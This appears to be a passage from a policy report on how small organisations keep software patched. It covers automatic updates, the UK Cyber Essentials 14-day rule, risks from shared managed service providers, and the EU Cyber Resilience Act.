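Rare, serious incidents are the ones that threaten a small firm's survival. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms thought a cyber security problem would probably put them out of business. The firms were predicting their own future, so the figure is better evidence of how exposed they feel than of how many fail.

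*Update Government Software*, CISA's advice to American state, local and tribal governments, notes the further problem that each office, such as the courts or the public safety department, often runs its own computers. Many also keep old software because they can't afford to replace it.

### Automatic updates and what they leave out

CISA tells these governments to turn on automatic updates for operating systems, browsers, security products and office software, especially on staff computers. This is usually the best choice for an organisation like the clinic, because it cannot test updates properly. Even if it tried each update on all ten computers, a fault that breaks one machine in 100 would show up only about 10% of the time, so it has to rely on the supplier's staged rollout to catch such faults.

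The clinic would struggle to recover from a bad update. The CrowdStrike failure, for example, required a manual repair that a receptionist is unlikely to know how to do. As a simple precaution, the clinic can set two of its ten computers to install updates a couple of days after the others, so that a bad update can't stop the whole clinic. Those two stay vulnerable a little longer, but that risk is usually acceptable for computers that outsiders can't reach.

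Automatic updates can also fail without anyone noticing. A computer that is switched off at night won't download them. CISA also advises reminding staff to restart their machines instead of just logging off.

Many systems don't update themselves at all:

| System | Why automatic updates often miss it | What a small organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Router, firewall or remote-access device | Many models wait for someone to install new software by hand | Buy a model that updates itself, or pay someone to check it |
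| Booking, accounting or other business software | The supplier may be tiny, or may send updates only on request | Ask the supplier how updates arrive, or use a version that the supplier hosts |
| Medical or industrial equipment | The manufacturer may have to approve every change | Keep it off the internet and off the office network |
| Anything the supplier has stopped supporting | No patches exist | Isolate it, watch it and plan to replace it |

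The clinic's most exposed machine is its router, which Windows updates don't patch. CISA warns that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, uses flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access devices to get into the systems that run public services. An organisation can expose fewer machines by moving its email and files from an office server to a hosted service. The hosting company then has to patch the server, and the customer mainly has to protect its accounts.

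### Cyber Essentials and the 14-day rule

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for organisations that have five basic protections in place: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the ordinary certificate, the organisation answers a questionnaire, a director signs it and an assessor checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's machines. Both certificates last a year.

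The scheme requires organisations to install updates for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days of release. The assessment has two questions about this limit, one covering operating systems, routers and firewalls and the other covering applications. Since April 2026, an organisation that answers no to either fails, however well it does on the rest, according to *Important Update* (2026) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An organisation also fails if it doesn't use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, on every cloud service that offers it. Organisations that had already opened an assessment account had six months to finish under the old rules, so the last of them ran out of time in late October.

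TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules* warns that patching once a month is no longer enough. If a firm installs updates every 30 days and suppliers release them at random times, a little over half will be more than 14 days old when installed. A firm that relies on automatic updates should meet the 14-day limit on its laptops without effort, but it could still fail because of its router, since the first of those two questions covers router software.

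IASME also changed the test for Cyber Essentials Plus after its audits caught a small number of organisations cheating. When assessors found missing updates on the machines they had picked to test, these organisations updated only those machines and passed the retest. Assessors now also test a new random sample of machines, and an organisation that fails a second time also loses its ordinary Cyber Essentials certificate.

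The second sample will catch a firm that has left most of its machines unpatched, but it may miss a few forgotten ones. If five of a firm's 100 laptops lack an update and the assessor picks ten at random, all ten will be up to date about 58% of the time, and the firm will pass. The test is still useful, but an attacker needs only one unpatched laptop.

Patching failures seem to be common among firms that try for the higher certificate. Net Sec Group's *Cyber Essentials Plus Patching Failure Casebook, Six Patterns the Assessor Sees Routinely* ranks patching as the second-largest source of recurring failures in the company's more than 800 assessments, after control of user accounts. The casebook covers one assessor's experience and doesn't include a failure rate.

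### Who gets certified

The organisations that most need Cyber Essentials are the least likely to join the scheme. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), from CyberSmart, which sells services to firms seeking certification, uses government data to divide the number of certificates by the number of UK businesses with employees. The last column shows what businesses told DSIT's interviewers.

| Size | Certificates per 100 businesses, year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 | Businesses that say they hold one |
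|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | 1.2 | 1.4 | |
| 10 to 49 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 50 to 249 | 20.2 | 23.8 | |
| 250 or more | 45.6 | 51.6 | 35% |
| All | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5% |

There are more certificates for large companies than large companies that claim to hold one, but more small businesses claim a certificate than there are certificates for them. A large company can hold several certificates for different parts of its business, so the count of certificates overstates how many large companies take part. For small businesses, some of the people interviewed were probably mistaken. Across all businesses, 18% said they didn't know whether they held this or a similar certificate.

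Certification is growing among organisations of every size, and the stricter marking hasn't visibly put firms off so far. Assessors issued 11,642 certificates from April to June 2026, 17% more than in the same months of 2025. Renewals equalled 85% of the certificates issued a year earlier, the bottom of their 85% to 90% range. Many of those firms could still use the old rules, so the next two sets of figures will be a better test.

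### Do certified firms suffer fewer attacks?

Supporters most often quote the figure that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, attributes it to the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate. An earlier figure, based on claims from 2022, was 80%. Neither figure comes with the number of claims behind it. The 80% figure compares organisations with the same insurance policy, which removes one difference between them, but firms that choose to get certified are probably more careful in other ways too.

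DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and, for comparison, 516 that never had. It didn't count successful attacks because these may be rare and organisations may not want to admit to them. The survey asked about confidence and understanding, and 82% of certificate holders were confident that the scheme's five protections worked. Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security, so confidence isn't good evidence of protection. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the protections in place without the scheme.

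The same evaluation cites laboratory work from 2015 in which the five protections blocked 99% of the internet vulnerabilities tested. This suggests that the protections work when a firm applies them fully, but small firms find that hard.

St. James's Place, a British financial advice company, required more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Some had only one or two people. Over 1,600 were certified within six months, and security incidents in the network have fallen by about 80% since 2023, the company's cyber security director, Matthew Smith, told IASME. This is the company's own figure, and nobody compared it with similar firms outside the network. The company ran training sessions and talks about real attacks at the same time, so part of the drop may have come from those. Smith also said the cost to the firms was not small. Still, the case shows that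 very small firms can meet a 14-day rule when a larger company pushes and helps them.

### One provider for hundreds of clients

A managed service provider is often the only realistic way for a small organisation to have someone on duty at weekends. Firms with small teams told DSIT's interviewers that round-the-clock cover was a major advantage of using one. One construction company's provider will "search for vulnerabilities and they will fix them".

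A provider can also test updates on more machines than any one client has. If it looks after 300 clients with ten computers each, it can install an update on 300 of those 3,000 machines first. A fault that breaks one machine in 100 would then show up about 95% of the time, compared with 10% if one client tested the update on all ten of its computers.

But the provider has to be able to install software on every client's machines, and an attacker who takes over its tools can do the same. The best-known example began on Friday 2 July 2021, just before a holiday weekend in the United States. The REvil ransomware group used a zero-day in VSA, a program from the American company Kaseya that providers use to manage their clients' computers, to send out ransomware disguised as an update. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers, but through them up to 1,500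 other businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop was not a Kaseya customer, but it had to close most of its 800 stores because its tills stopped working.

Dutch researchers had reported the flaw to Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on the patch when the attack came, so a repair deadline for providers would not have helped. A deadline might have helped in 2025, when ransomware groups used flaws in SimpleHelp, another remote-management program. The supplier had released patches in January. In May an attacker used one provider's copy of SimpleHelp to send ransomware to its clients, probably through those flaws, and in June CISA warned that ransomware groups had in the same way reached customers of a utility billing software company. Prompt patching by one company would have protected all its clients. Later that year, the Qilin ransomware group got into more than 20 South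 Korean financial firms through an IT provider they shared.

Sharing a provider can reduce the average harm while making the worst case much worse. Suppose each of 300 clients would face a 1% chance of ransomware a year on its own, about the rate in DSIT's survey, so that three would be hit in an average year. Now suppose a provider prevents all of those attacks but has a 0.5% chance each year of a breach that reaches every client. The average falls to 1.5 victims a year, but a breach would hit all 300 clients at once, perhaps including a town's clinic, school and council. There would not be enough specialists to help them all in the same week.

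Only 12% of businesses with fewer than 10 staff, and 22% of those with 10 to 49, review the risks from their direct suppliers. Most small businesses would not know what to ask. A regulator could do the checking for them. The EU's NIS2 rules already cover managed service providers, and so would Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had finished its committee stage in the House of Commons by May 2026 (DSIT, 2026). Both mainly cover medium and large providers, though, so a two-person company that looks after a local clinic's computers would usually be exempt.

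### Making the manufacturer responsible

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of hardware and software to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates must install automatically by default, with an easy way to turn this off. A small firm would then get most patches without doing anything.

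The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, and its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the other duties, including the one on automatic updates, start on 11 December 2027.

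Authorities can't fine manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, and these companies can use simpler paperwork and pay lower fees for outside assessments. They still have to fix flaws in their products. That seems the right limit on the relief, since a flaw in a small company's router is as dangerous to the clinic as one in a large company's.

The Act will do little for the equipment that small organisations already own. Its update duties cover products sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer later changes them substantially, though its reporting duty covers them regardless. Medical devices have their own EU law and fall outside the Act. The duty to update automatically doesn't cover products for industrial settings where an unexpected update could disrupt work. The clinic would benefit when it next buys a router, but the Act wouldn't make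 its X-ray machine safer.

Mayoral-Vilches argues in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) that AI has already undermined the Act. A manufacturer must assess a product before selling it, when it must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and repeats the assessment only after a substantial change. This makes sense if finding flaws is slow, skilled work, but an AI agent might find a hidden flaw the following week for about $100 an attempt. The product would then be easy to attack even though neither it nor its certificate had changed. The paper also argues that attacks will become too constant for reports of individual cases to mean much, and that fixes can't keep up with exploits.

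Mayoral-Vilches accepts that the Act can cope with more flaws, because it lets manufacturers deal with the riskiest first. For the other problems, the paper proposes replacing the one-time assessment with continuous checks and defence by AI agents. It describes a test on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, in which an AI defender contained attacks that took over both machines when the defender was absent. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents, so the company would gain if regulators accepted the proposal.

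The criticism of the one-time assessment is sound, and a certificate isn't evidence that a product is still secure a year later. But the Act also requires manufacturers to keep fixing flaws after the sale, and fast exploits make that duty more important. For the clinic, it matters most that the router's maker writes a patch quickly and that the router installs it. An AI defender in every router could help against attacks that come before the patch, but it could also cut off the clinic by mistake, with nobody there to reverse it.

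### Are short deadlines fair to small firms?

CISA's three-day deadline doesn't bind small private firms, but their customers and insurers can require them to meet it. The objection is that a deadline doesn't give a firm more staff. A clinic whose contractor can't come until after the deadline will be no safer, and will also have broken its contract. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of Cyber Essentials certificates went to organisations that a customer, insurer, regulator or grant provider had required to get one, so a firm that fails under the new marking can lose business. A firm that never applied for a certificate loses nothing new, so a rule like this can be hardest on small firms that are trying to improve.

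The counterargument is that attackers don't spare organisations for being small. Koch argues that AI agents make small firms worth attacking, because an agent can research each one with little effort. This is a forecast, but the PaperCut campaign fits it, because the attacker's agents hit far more organisations than anyone would likely choose by hand.

Both arguments are right, which is a reason to base deadlines on how exposed a machine is rather than on the size of its owner. A small firm may have only two or three devices that strangers can reach over the internet. Three days is a reasonable target for those if someone gets the warning and can at least unplug the device. For office computers, 14 days and automatic updates are usually enough. A longer deadline for every machine in a small firm would leave the router, which attackers are most likely to find, vulnerable for longer.

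### Help that small organisations can get

| Kind of help | What it would do for the clinic | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines graded by exposure | Puts the router first and lets other work wait | The study of state-linked attacks supports speeding up a few repairs and postponing the rest |
| Subsidies | Could pay for a new router or more of the contractor's time | The cost of certification was not small for the firms at St. James's Place, but that doesn't show that subsidies reduce attacks |
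| Shared services | Someone gets the warning at the weekend and acts on it | Clients value the cover, but nobody has compared their break-ins with those of similar firms |
| Free scanning | Shows that outsiders can reach a router with a known flaw | Long-open flaws fell by 31% among non-federal users of CISA's service |

Free scanning has the best evidence, but that evidence is about repairs, not break-ins, and organisations that sign up may be more likely to patch anyway. Users don't need a list of their equipment, because the scanner looks for exposed machines itself. It can't detect the clinic's laptops or its X-ray machine, and someone still has to read the report and fix the problems.

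Britain's National Cyber Security Centre offers similar help. It runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks, and a free Cyber Action Toolkit that takes very small firms through the basics, according to ACCA's *NCSC cybersecurity update*, a notice for accountants. But few small firms are likely to hear about them from the centre, since only 1% of businesses in DSIT's survey named it as a source of advice. Outside consultants and IT providers were the most common source, at 27%, so they are probably best placed to sign their clients up.

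Subsidising so many firms is expensive. Giving £100 to each of Britain's roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees would cost about £140 million, and £100 would pay for very little of a contractor's time. The money would achieve more if the government spent it on a service that many firms can use, or on the small providers that look after hundreds of them.

CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) describes Cyber Shield, a planned British service, shared nationally, that would use AI agents to find and fix security problems across the country at machine speed. It could help organisations that will never have their own security staff. But if it can change settings on their machines, it would also be the largest managed service provider in Britain, and a mistake or break-in there could affect far more organisations than the break-in at Kaseya did. It would need staged rollouts, limits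 on what its agents can access, and people on call, as any well-run provider does.
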